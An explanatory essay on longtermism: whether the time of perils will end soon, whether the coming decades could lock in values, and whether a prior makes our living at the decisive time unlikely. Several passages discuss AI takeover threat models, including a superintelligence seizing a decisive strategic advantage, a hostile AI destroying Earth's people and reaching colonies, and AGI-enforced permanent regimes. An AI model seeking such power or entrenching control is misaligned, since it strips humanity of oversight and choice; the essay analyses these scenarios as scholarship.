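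If r = 20%, f = 10% and N = 2, the first term is 0.036v and the second is 1.6% of V_SAFE. With a later risk of 0.1% a century, V_SAFE is 999v and the total is about 16v. (One sentence in Thorstad's preprint gives 160 for this case, but its table and the formula both give 16.) The table shows how quickly the value falls as the danger lasts longer.

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
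| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Humanity has a 64% chance of reaching safety if the danger lasts two centuries, but only a 1.2% chance if it lasts twenty. In the longer case, most efforts to save the future will be wasted when some later disaster strikes. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces that risk every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time left.

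In this model, the people with the most influence live in the last dangerous century. If the later risk is 0.1%, cutting their century's risk by a tenth is worth 20v, however long the danger lasted before them. If the perils go on for twenty centuries, the same cut now is worth only 0.4v. So a time of perils must end soon if it is to support the claim that people now alive are decisive.

The later risk also has to be extremely low. The 0.01% in the bottom row is Ord's figure for natural risk alone, so to reach it humanity would have to remove practically all the danger from its own technology. It would then last another million years on average. To last a billion years on average, it would have to reduce the risk to one in ten million per century, which would also mean dealing with asteroids and supervolcanoes.

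Thorstad sees no good reason to expect such a fall in risk. Pessimists think the risk is high because new technology has given people more power to destroy, and future technology will presumably give them even more.

### Will people become wise enough?

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord agrees, and compares humanity to a young person who may yet acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad complains that neither says why we should expect humanity to acquire such virtues or how much they would reduce the risk.

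He tries to estimate what unity could achieve. If a country with 5% of the world's population cares only about its own citizens and then joins a world government, the number of people it cares about grows twentyfold. Preventing extinction therefore becomes at most twenty times as important to it. For India or China, each with over 15% of the world's people, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Humanity needs a two-thousandfold reduction to get the risk from 20% to 0.01%.

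This comparison isn't convincing, because making safety twenty times as important doesn't necessarily make the world twenty times as safe. A government that cared slightly more about safety might adopt a moderately expensive measure if it would remove nearly all the danger, but even caring a thousand times more won't help if no measure works.

Some governments have appointed commissioners for future generations, but voters may reject a government that is much more patient than they are. Investigators helped make airlines much safer by studying crashes, but nobody will be able to learn from human extinction in the same way. Greater wisdom would probably help, but nobody has shown that it would help enough or that humanity will gain it soon.

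### Will richer societies buy safety?

Aschenbrenner (2020) made a more precise economic argument in *Existential risk and growth*, suggesting that humanity has become rich enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for adequate protection. As people get richer, existential risk might rise and then fall. Some economists think pollution follows this pattern, which they call an environmental Kuznets curve.

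In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model, better technology lets people consume more but also makes the world more dangerous. People can reduce the danger by giving up some consumption, for instance by banning a risky process or paying to detect pandemics. While they are poor, they value extra consumption too much to give any up, and the risk rises. As they get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have a better future to protect, so they spend a growing share of their wealth on safety.

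Whether this is enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare. If it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare approaches a ceiling. In the model, humanity has a chance of escaping man-made catastrophe for ever only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

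They illustrate this with a simulation that starts in 1949. The risk reaches 0.1% a year by about now, peaks around 2049 and then falls, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak isn't a prediction. Even in this hopeful case, the risk under their formula eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. More than nine tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, and most of that would fall on people not yet born.

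Thorstad objected that consumption drove the risk in the 2020 model, whereas the dangers from pathogens and AI grow with technology. In the 2024 model, the risk depends directly on technology, which addresses this objection.

The model doesn't answer Ord's doubts about whether money can buy safety. It assumes people could always reduce the risk by spending all the gains from new technology on protection. Without that assumption, catastrophe in the model is certain unless consumption falls to zero. But some protective technologies are themselves dangerous. A machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord thinks developing such machines now would be a bad idea.

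The model also has a single planner who makes the best choice for everyone, but real countries would each prefer that another country pay for preventing a global disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could stop the risk from falling as the model predicts. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build AI with human-level abilities. More resources for each firm always bring that AI closer, but they can raise or lower the risk of disaster.

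Rich countries seem to be spending more on some kinds of safety. Clancy points to the growing share of research devoted to health, and to a sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules. Much less goes to preventing existential catastrophe. Ord estimated in 2020 that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on that, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a great underestimate, partly because regulations also make people give up consumption for safety. But the general trend towards safety doesn't show that people will spend enough to prevent existential catastrophe.

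If growing wealth does end the danger, faster progress could make humanity safer by shortening the time it spends at risk. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping progress would make an eventual catastrophe certain, because people would live with today's dangers forever. In a revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

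However, this reasoning is much weaker if each new invention carries a one-off risk when people first develop it. Reaching the inventions sooner doesn't reduce their number, and rushing to develop several at once could make each more dangerous. Superhuman AI might carry this kind of risk.

### Would settling space help?

Sagan also thought that any civilisation would have to settle space to survive. The mathematics can look encouraging. Suppose humanity has ten self-sufficient settlements, each with an independent 20% chance of destruction per century. The chance of losing all ten in the same century is about one in ten million, and at that rate humanity would last about a billion years on average.

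But this depends on the dangers being independent. If there is also a 1% chance per century of a disaster that destroys every settlement, the total risk per century can never fall below 1%. With that minimum risk, the value in Thorstad's table is only 1.6v, even if the time of perils lasts just two centuries.

Natural disasters mostly strike planets independently, since an asteroid that hits Earth will miss Mars, but they are a tiny part of the danger in Ord's estimate. Thorstad suspects that an AI able to take over Earth, or terrorists able to infect everyone on it, could also reach a colony elsewhere in the solar system. Settlements around other stars might have years of warning, but people won't build them for many millennia, which is far too late to make the time of perils short.

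Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that humanity needs only a few settlements to survive. Some people might leave Earth for religious or moral reasons and cut off contact. A hostile AI that spreads as information needs someone to receive it, so a colony that refused all messages might escape.

A commenter on Rendall's essay objected that an AI could send a physical weapon instead. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and a colony there would be much easier to destroy than life on Earth. Rendall thought that an AI would have little reason to attack and that distance would favour the defenders. The commenter answered that an AI that killed everyone on Earth for their resources might want Pluto's too. So the colonies are probably safe only from AI systems that don't care about them, and such systems might also spare isolated people on Earth.

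### Could AI end the danger?

Thorstad's argument leaves out the possibility that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every other risk. He mentions this in a footnote but says the questions involved are too difficult for one paper. The omission is serious if the forecasts of superhuman AI within decades are even roughly right, and Rendall says it puts "a big asterisk" on the argument.

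Rendall gives two reasons why AI might make a long future more likely than Thorstad's model suggests. First, the danger from AI may come only once. If superintelligence turns out to be impossible, or if people build it and survive, they might not face the same risk every century. This alone wouldn't make humanity safe. If half of a 20% risk per century came from AI and then disappeared, the remaining 10% would still leave an expected future of only nine centuries.

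His other reason is more important. A superintelligence with a permanent lead over its rivals might also prevent wars, stop engineered plagues and deflect asteroids if it were benevolent, but it would itself be an existential catastrophe if it were malevolent.

Rendall thinks it reasonable to give a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, whether AI, space settlement or a development nobody has foreseen. When a commenter asked why the figure shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, he said it was just his subjective judgement.

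Even a 5% chance that the danger will end makes reducing risk now much more valuable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the danger will last two centuries and then fall to 0.01%, and a 95% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 8v, rather than 0.1v. If the risk would instead fall to one in ten million, the effort is worth about 8,000v. To defend his conclusion, Thorstad therefore has to show that a large fall in risk is very unlikely, not just that nobody has good evidence for one. His arguments about wisdom, wealth and space don't show this for AI.

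Uncertainty about the present risk has a similar effect. At Stern's figure of 0.1% a year, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for ten thousand years. If Stern's figure and one ten times lower are equally likely to be right, the chance is about 18%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the risk was low all along, and then there may never have been a time of perils.

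Of the four ways the danger might end, only AI could plausibly work within the lifetimes of most people now alive. The argument that the perils will end with this generation therefore depends on AI arriving soon and making other dangers much smaller. If AI arrives soon but doesn't greatly reduce the other dangers, people in 2150 will still face them, and may have as much influence over the outcome as we do.

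## Could the coming decades fix the values of the long future?

A generation could also be decisive by fixing the values that everyone afterwards lives by. Value lock-in means that one set of values or institutions controls the future indefinitely. Unlike extinction, it leaves people alive, and they may even prosper, but their choices would have little effect on where civilisation ends up.

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and novelist, described how this could happen in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), two decades before Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines. Lewis examined the phrase "Man's conquest of Nature" and concluded that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. A plane passenger, for example, depends on people who sell him the flight, could refuse to, and can also use planes to bomb him. Contraception gives people now alive power over later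 generations, because they decide who will exist. With selective breeding, they would also decide what their descendants are like.

Every generation has some power over the next, and it limits the power of earlier ones by rebelling against tradition. Lewis imagined an age that could use eugenics and a perfected psychology to make its descendants whatever it pleased. Those descendants might own wonderful machines, but "we have pre-ordained how they are to use them". Human power would therefore peak in a single age, in the hands of a few hundred people, and everyone born later would be weaker. For the sake of argument, Lewis placed this age in the thirtieth century, though he thought the final stage was perhaps not far off.

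His other argument was about how those few hundred people, whom he called the Conditioners, would choose. Earlier teachers passed on a morality that they thought bound them too. The Conditioners would decide what sort of conscience everyone has, so they couldn't use conscience to guide that decision. Lewis thought they would end up following their strongest impulse, which might depend on their digestion or the weather. This argument relies on his belief that people need objective values to have any reason for preferring one impulse to another. Someone who rejects that belief can answer that the Conditioners would choose by the values they grew up with, as everyone does. But the argument about power doesn't depend on a theory of value. It assumes only that the technique works and that some group can use it on everyone.

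Bostrom's version replaces breeding with AI. He thinks the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. As MacAskill (2019) describes this view in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, an AI that keeps improving itself might overtake the combined intelligence of humanity within days or weeks, and could then use all the resources it can reach for its own goals. If people managed to control the AI, their preferences would determine the outcome instead, and MacAskill notes that those people could be everyone or a small group.

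In the same post, he credits Carl Shulman with a more general argument, close to Lewis's, that the pivotal moment comes when people learn to engineer the motivations of the next generation through AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing. This version doesn't require a machine to take over, or anything to happen within weeks.

### Is extinction a special case?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill disputes the view that extinction is the only event whose effects will predictably last. Many longtermists hold this view because they expect the effects of everything else to fade over millions of years. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens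 would eventually settle our part of the universe.

If both probabilities are 50%, our region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. If the replacements were as good as human civilisation on average, preventing extinction would be worth a quarter of what it would be if nothing could replace us. These probabilities are guesses, but the reasoning makes extinction look less distinctive, because preventing it would mostly affect who runs the future, which lock-in also affects.

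The same applies to an AI takeover. AI systems that killed everyone would probably build their own civilisation, so anyone who thinks a takeover would be a disaster for the very long run has to judge that civilisation worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgement but refuse to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

He prefers the definition of lock-in given in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Under the paper's definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. He prefers this to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because the rulers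 of a permanent regime might be able to change it but never want to.

This makes lock-in a matter of degree. *What is lock-in?* gives Riedel's stricter definition, which requires a single decision-making AGI at the top of the world order with values that never change. Several rival powers could produce lock-in under the first definition but not under Riedel's.

### A constitution that enforces itself

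MacAskill summarises how Finnveden and his co-authors think a country, company or alliance that dominates the world could make a constitution last forever. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It would then put that AGI in charge, or build all police and military robots to obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones. It would store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many places, and regularly reload an original copy to check that the systems in daily use hadn't drifted as they learned. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

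Storage is the easiest part. Suppose the weights take up 16 trillion bits, and each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would pick up about 16 million errors a year. With seven copies, a computer could compare them annually and restore each bit to the majority value. An error would then survive only if the same bit flipped in at least four copies in the same year, which would happen about once in 1.8 billion years. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover a flaw in the original or tampering by people who can alter every copy.

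The other steps are harder, and most need political conditions as well as engineering.

| Step | Engineering | Politics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give an AI the chosen goal | training that reliably produces the goal, for which no agreed method exists | the people in charge settle on a constitution |
| Preserve the goal | copying and error correction, which already work | nobody with access sabotages the copies |
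| Enforce it | AI and robots that can replace soldiers, police and officials | people give them control, or fail to prevent it |
| Check for drift | a way to tell whether a changed AI still has the original goal | the rulers accept the result |
| Keep outsiders away | defences that no rival can overcome | one power dominates, or rivals reach a lasting settlement |

Lock-in could follow even if the first step goes wrong. As Bostrom fears, an AGI with a goal that nobody intended could copy and defend that goal by the same methods.

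Enforcement depends most on politics. Even dictators now need officers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that automated armies and bureaucracies could remove this check because they could stay loyal permanently. But until these systems are ready, the people they will replace can still refuse to cooperate.

Longer lives could have a similar effect. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. That conclusion seems hasty, because Stalin had many of his closest colleagues killed, and his copies would have the same reasons to distrust one another. Identical values would keep a regime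 stable only if they included a willingness to let another copy rule.

Lock-in might happen even if no one tries to seize power. After AGI, most new minds will probably be artificial, and their makers will choose what those minds want. A regime could design citizens who sincerely support it, and would then not need to spy on them. Well-meaning designers could also lock in values by giving every new mind the moral views of their own day. MacAskill suspects that moral progress depends partly on new people growing up without the convictions of older generations, as Max Planck thought scientific progress did. If so, a society that designs its new minds this way might lose its main way of discovering moral mistakes.

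### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

None of these methods has to be perfect from the start. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can very probably hold power for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, then use those to secure forty. If this continues, they have reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

The argument depends mainly on each term being twice as long as the last. A regime with a 1% chance of falling in each decade would last about a thousand years on average. If its first term lasted a decade and each later term doubled in length, however, 27 terms would cover more than a billion years. With a 99% chance of surviving each term, the regime would have a 76% chance of lasting that long. With a 90% chance, it would have only a 6% chance. So the argument requires rulers to be very secure in every term, even as the terms get longer,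 which is possible only if their methods of control keep improving.

Escape velocity also means that the decisive choices may come long before the technology that makes their results permanent. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, with changes, for more than two centuries. MacAskill thinks the country could build superintelligence first and that AGI could then enforce institutions based on those values. In that case, the founders would be partly responsible for the values of the long future.

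### How pivotal does MacAskill think this century is?

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will turn out either well or badly, and both look equally likely today. A fall of a third would be like learning enough by 2100 to put the chance of a good outcome at either 79% or 21%.

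Expected reductions in variance add up over time, and their sum can't exceed the total variance. So if he is right, at most two later centuries can be expected to reduce it by as much as this one.

MacAskill's 2025 estimate is about how pivotal this century is, so it doesn't contradict his earlier judgment that we are quite unlikely to live at the most influential time ever. He illustrates the difference with a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the whole future of humanity but no way of knowing it. Her time would have been pivotal but not especially influential, because she couldn't have used the chance to do good on purpose. The 2025 estimate is about pivotality because it concerns variance, which falls when the future becomes settled, whether or not anyone understands what is happening.

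He does seem to have changed his mind about space. In his earlier chapter he suspected that people might stay mainly on Earth for thousands of years. By 2025 he thought widespread settlement of other star systems could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. He calculates that the Sun emits, in minutes or hours, enough energy to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to light speed.

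His more recent work is largely about institutions. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists essays from January 2026 on AGI and world government and on a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. Another, written with Mia Taylor, is titled *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, so he evidently doesn't assume that people can do more good if AGI comes soon.

### Why did earlier attempts fail?

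People have often tried to fix values permanently and have usually failed. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Constitutions, empires and religions that lasted much longer have also drifted from what their founders wanted.

MacAskill accepts that history has been in constant flux, but he compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins and then stops. He expects it to stop because AGI could remove the limits that have kept history changing. Rulers have so far had to die, couldn't choose their successors' values, and couldn't build institutions that stayed loyal to them. Mary's case fits this explanation well, since her policy ended because she died and her half-sister disagreed with her, and an AGI could have kept enforcing her laws after her death in 1558.

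Some attempts to fix values did have lasting effects. Pope Innocent III began a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Eliminating a set of values may be easier than keeping one in place, so a partial lock-in could happen even if nobody can make a constitution permanent.

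The roulette comparison is less convincing as a forecast, because removing the known causes of change doesn't remove the unknown ones. A ruler who lived for ten thousand years would have plenty of time to change his mind. MacAskill answers that people may learn to edit their own beliefs, so that a zealot could make himself unable to doubt his religion. Some zealots probably would do this, but a ruler who can no longer learn from evidence may be worse at staying in power.

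In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history. He calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says it had no detailed technical report behind it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail, but its argument is still about institutions that nobody has built.

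### Rivals and slow progress

Rival powers might prevent one another from controlling the future. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, even a weak country could keep its territory. That would preserve some variety, but it could also make the division of territory permanent. MacAskill imagines star systems going to whoever arrives first, or to the highest bidder. If nobody can conquer a star system, the groups that are strongest or richest when the systems are claimed could keep their share indefinitely. Two countries could also sign a treaty that AI systems on both sides enforce forever, provided each country can inspect the other's AI well enough to trust it.

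Such a balance might not last, since attackers eventually overcame both castles and trenches. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill co-wrote, suggests that swarms of small drones may favour attackers, because they currently cost much less to build than to stop. Defence might still gain the advantage in the end, but the world would first have to get through a period in which one side could conquer the other.

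Whether rivals stay level also depends on whether the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose an economy's size after *t* periods is e^*t*, which is ordinary exponential growth, and one country is a single period ahead of another. Its economy is always 2.7 times as large. If size is instead e^(*t*²), so that the growth rate keeps rising, the leader's economy is 20 times as large after one period and almost 150 times as large after two. A small lead then becomes overwhelming even though both countries follow the same path. If AI produces fast growth at a steady rate, rivals are much more likely to keep each other in check.

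Slow progress would also give people time to notice mistakes. If AI packed a century of technological progress into ten years, a government elected for four years would face forty years' worth of inventions in a single term. At today's pace, those inventions would be spread over ten terms. Leaders might still entrench themselves gradually, but their opponents would have many more chances to stop them.

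### Can anyone steer it?

A lock-in gives people influence only if they can steer it. If the outcome depended on which of several equally careless companies happened to finish first, this century would be pivotal, but people wouldn't know which company to help. MacAskill similarly argues that people who don't know which values are right might do better to leave the decision about what to lock in to others who understand more.

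Influence may also be very unequal. MacAskill gives the example of a farmer in the Central African Republic, who may have no opportunity to shape the long-run future even if this is the most influential time in history. If Lewis was right that a few hundred people would hold the power, nearly everyone else alive at the time would be in the farmer's position, except to the extent that they could vote, protest or refuse to help.

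*Persistent Path-Dependence* is part of a series called *Better Futures*, which also proposes actions to improve the long run. A forum reply, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, says that many of these actions may not have the intended effect, or any effect, but that they can still be expected to help on average, provided that a good deal of persistent path-dependence arises this century.

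### What would put lock-in within our lifetimes?

The coming decades could fix the values of the long future only if AI became able to do the work of soldiers and officials in that time. Genetic engineering alone would almost certainly be too slow, because even the first designed children would take decades to reach positions of power. If AI stalls, the age that can shape its descendants could easily come in the twenty-third century, or in Lewis's thirtieth.

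Power would also have to become concentrated, or divided among rivals who can't dislodge one another. Then the people or AI systems that hold it would have to want to keep it. MacAskill thinks many would, because power helps to promote almost any value, and even a decent government might fear that fascists would take over if it left the future open. Finally, their control would have to survive every later attempt to undo it.

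In August 2025, the Forethought essay cited forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%. If each of the other three conditions has a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 26%. At 90% each it would be 56%, and at 30% each only 2%. The result depends mostly on the three political conditions, and there is much less evidence about them than about AI.

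Even if all four hold, the people who choose the values might not be alive when those values become permanent. If a government secures its first ten years of power in 2040 and nobody can remove it after 2120, the best chance to influence the outcome may come before 2040, when its opponents can still vote it out.

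## How likely is it, before any evidence, that we live at the decisive time?

Anyone who thinks the coming decades may well fix the values of the long future must also think that, of all the people who will ever live, they may well be alive at about the most important time. MacAskill thinks this should make them suspicious. Before considering AI or engineered plagues, he puts the probability that we would be so influential so low that he doubts any current argument could overcome it.

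A prior is the probability you give a claim before weighing the specific evidence. The Bayes factor measures the strength of that evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. You turn the prior into odds and multiply by the Bayes factor to get the new odds. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test comes out positive for 99% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. A positive result has a Bayes factor of 99, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into odds of about 1 to 10, so a person who tests positive probably doesn't have the disease even though the test is very good.

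(A footnote in MacAskill's chapter defines the Bayes factor as the odds after the evidence, which here would be about 0.1 instead of 99. His calculations use the usual meaning.)

### One guest among a trillion trillion

To set the prior, MacAskill uses Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all observers in your reference class (the group you count yourself among). *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) gives the example of a party with 20 guests. If all you know is that the host secretly admires four of them, you should be 20% confident that you are one of the four. Only one guest can be the one the host admires most, so the chance that it is you is 5%.

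MacAskill applies the same rule to everyone who will ever live. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, which allows for 10,000 trillion future people even with only a billion per century. If humanity also settles one in a thousand of the galaxy's hundred billion stars, and each supports as many people as Earth, the total is a trillion trillion. A person's chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, roughly the odds of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

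Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.05) has a Bayes factor of around 3. Even a factor of 100, which scientists conventionally call "decisive", would raise the probability only to one in a million. The arguments for a time of perils or for lock-in are informal and mostly concern events that haven't happened, and MacAskill sees no reason to trust them much more than a good trial, let alone three million times more.

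A low prior isn't always a serious obstacle to believing a claim. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet you can be confident of the order after looking at the cards. MacAskill gives this example himself, but he thinks our living at the decisive time is more like finding the pack in perfect order, which would make you doubt that anyone had shuffled it.

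A rival rule is the self-indication assumption. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper about why we see no aliens, describes it as reasoning as if you came from the set of all possible observers, not just those who actually exist. This favours theories on which many people exist. MacAskill also accepts this rule, but it doesn't support the claim about influence, because it makes a vast future more probable without making you any more likely to be among the most influential people in it.

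### Does the chance fall with time?

Toby Ord agrees that the available evidence couldn't overcome so low a prior. He thinks MacAskill chose the wrong one.

MacAskill's prior gives someone born in ten million years the same chance of being decisive as someone born now. Ord thinks the chance should fall with time, because an early extinction or lock-in prevents any later one. Suppose such an event has a 1% chance of happening in each century if it hasn't happened already. At the outset, the chance that it will happen in the first century is 1%, in the hundredth 0.37%, and in the thousandth less than one in two million.

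Nobody knows the real chance per century, so Ord turns to a rule of Laplace's. Suppose that at the start every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and that *n* centuries then pass without the event. The chance that it happens in the next century is

1/(*n* + 2)

The chance is one half at the start, a third after one quiet century and a quarter after two, because each quiet century makes the high values less believable. Ord counts 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*, which gives 1 in 2,002. (With 300,000 years of human history, it would be 1 in 3,002.) But he prefers a Jeffreys prior, which treats values near 0 and 100% as more likely than those in the middle. This changes the formula to 1/(2*n* + 2) and the chance to about 1 in 4,000.

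These figures give every century equal weight, although far fewer people lived in the early ones. Ord thinks counting lifetimes makes more sense. By his estimate, about a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts as about a twentieth of history so far. That gives a chance of about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with the Jeffreys prior. These numbers are rough. Using Mogensen's figures of 7.7 billion people alive and 100 billion ever born, Laplace's rule gives about 1 in 13.

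From Ord's prior of 1 in 20, a Bayes factor of only about 2 is enough to raise the probability to 10%. Evidence as strong as a single trial with p = 0.05 would be more than enough to do this, but it would have almost no effect on MacAskill's prior.

### Problems with Laplace's rule

MacAskill objects that the answer depends heavily on when you start counting. He lists several possible starting points, and rough dates for some of them give these results:

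| Start of the count | Centuries so far | Chance for this century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial revolution | 3 | 1 in 5 |
| Civilisation | 50 | 1 in 52 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 2,000 | 1 in 2,002 |
| Genus *Homo* | 25,000 | about 1 in 25,000 |
| Mammals | 2 million | about 1 in 2 million |

Ord replies that the starting date matters much less if you count people, because so few lived in the earliest periods. But starting too late would still distort the result. Counting from the industrial revolution would leave out most of the people who have ever lived and make the chance several times higher.

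MacAskill's own rule also depends on whom you count, but he doesn't see this as a problem, because counting a different group changes the claim, and different claims should have different probabilities. For example, your chance of being the funniest person in Scotland is about 1 in 5 million, while your chance of being the funniest person in the world is about 1 in 7.5 billion.

Laplace's rule also gives odd results for other superlatives. The first person ever born would have to give a 50% chance to being the strongest person who will ever live, even if she knew that billions would follow her. And the probabilities can fail to add up. Suppose there will only ever be three people, and each applies the rule to being the most influential:

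1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

One of the three has to be the most influential, so the total should be 1.

Ord answers that he would use the rule where an early event rules out later ones, or where nobody knows how many people there will be, but not for superlatives in general. The first example doesn't count against him because a strong woman doesn't stop anyone stronger from being born. The second isn't a problem either if the rule is about an event such as lock-in, because the missing quarter is then the chance that no lock-in happens while those three people are alive.

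MacAskill also objects that Laplace's rule gives inconsistent results for more specific events. If you know nothing about lock-in, the rule assigns the same chance to a lock-in of Kantian, fascist or utilitarian values. Adding up enough of these chances makes some kind of lock-in this century almost certain. Ord instead first estimates how long it would take for each kind of event to have a 50% chance of happening, then uses the rule only to adjust for the time that has passed without it. This makes the results consistent, but it requires opinions about particular events before you can set the prior.

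The worst problem for Ord's prior is that it makes our history so far very unlikely. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event was only 1 in 2,001. Ord concedes that this counts against the prior, though he doesn't think it rules the prior out. If each human lifetime counts as a trial, instead of each century, the chance falls to about one in a hundred billion.

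This also weakens another of Ord's arguments, that anyone unsure which prior to use should mix the two, and that the mixture would still give a substantial chance. MacAskill asked whether the long quiet past should count against priors like Ord's. If you had trusted Laplace's rule and some rival equally at the start, and the rival correctly predicted 2,000 quiet centuries, your trust in Laplace's rule should have fallen from 50% to about 1 in 2,000. The rule's 1 in 2,002 chance for the next century would then add only about 1 in 4 million to your estimate. Ord granted that mixing the priors at the start could reduce or even eliminate the effect he had relied on.

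However, the event's absence from past centuries is weak evidence about the present if nobody then could have caused it. People in 50,000 BC could not create a plague or a permanent world government. Laplace's rule counts their century as a trial in which the event did not happen, but we can learn very little from that century about one with AI. This is an equally good reason not to take 1 in 20 too seriously and not to infer from 2,000 centuries without the event that the chance must be tiny.

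### Does MacAskill's method prove too much?

Ord's main objection is that MacAskill's method would practically rule out extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century. If humanity died out in the next hundred years, it would not be surprising if this century or the next were the most influential. So if it is nearly impossible for the most influential time to be so close, extinction in that period must be nearly impossible too. Ord thinks nobody should be able to reach that conclusion without studying specific risks such as weapons and viruses.

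Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, quantified a similar objection. In the first version of the argument, MacAskill assumed a 0.01% chance that civilisation would last a trillion years. If the risk of civilisation ending is the same in each of those ten billion centuries, it can be only about 0.00000009% per century. Most estimates of the risk this century are millions of times higher.

MacAskill replied in *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)* that he had stated the prior badly. He had meant only that it is very unlikely that the future will be vast *and* that we will be among its most influential people. This doesn't specify how likely a vast future is, so extinction this century, which would prevent one, could still be quite probable. Shlegeris accepted that the correction answered this objection but kept his others.

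The corrected prior no longer counts against someone who says humanity may soon destroy itself, unless they add that, if we survive, trillions of people will follow who matter less than we do.

### When nobody knows how many people will live

Mogensen thinks MacAskill's definition misses what Parfit and others meant. If you knew that we lived at the hinge of history in MacAskill's sense, you would know that humanity was going to survive for a very long time, so you would have no reason to work urgently on preventing extinction. Parfit concluded nearly the opposite from the danger we are in.

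Mogensen's remedy is to require only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical. A small chance of a vast future can make this average astronomical even if there is a large chance that humanity will die out soon, and this changes the prior enormously.

William Kiely, whom Mogensen credits with similar points, gave an example in centuries. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that civilisation lasts exactly 1,000 centuries. The expected number of centuries is about 900, so it is tempting to say that this century has a 1 in 900 chance of being the most influential. But in the short future it is the only century left, so it is bound to be the most influential one from now on. The correct chance is

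(10% × 1) + (90% × 1/1,000) = 10.09%

If *N* is the number of centuries, the prior probability that ours is the decisive one is E(1/*N*), the expected value of the reciprocal. Very short futures contribute most to this value. It is easy to mistake it for 1/E(*N*), the reciprocal of the expected number, which depends mostly on very long futures.

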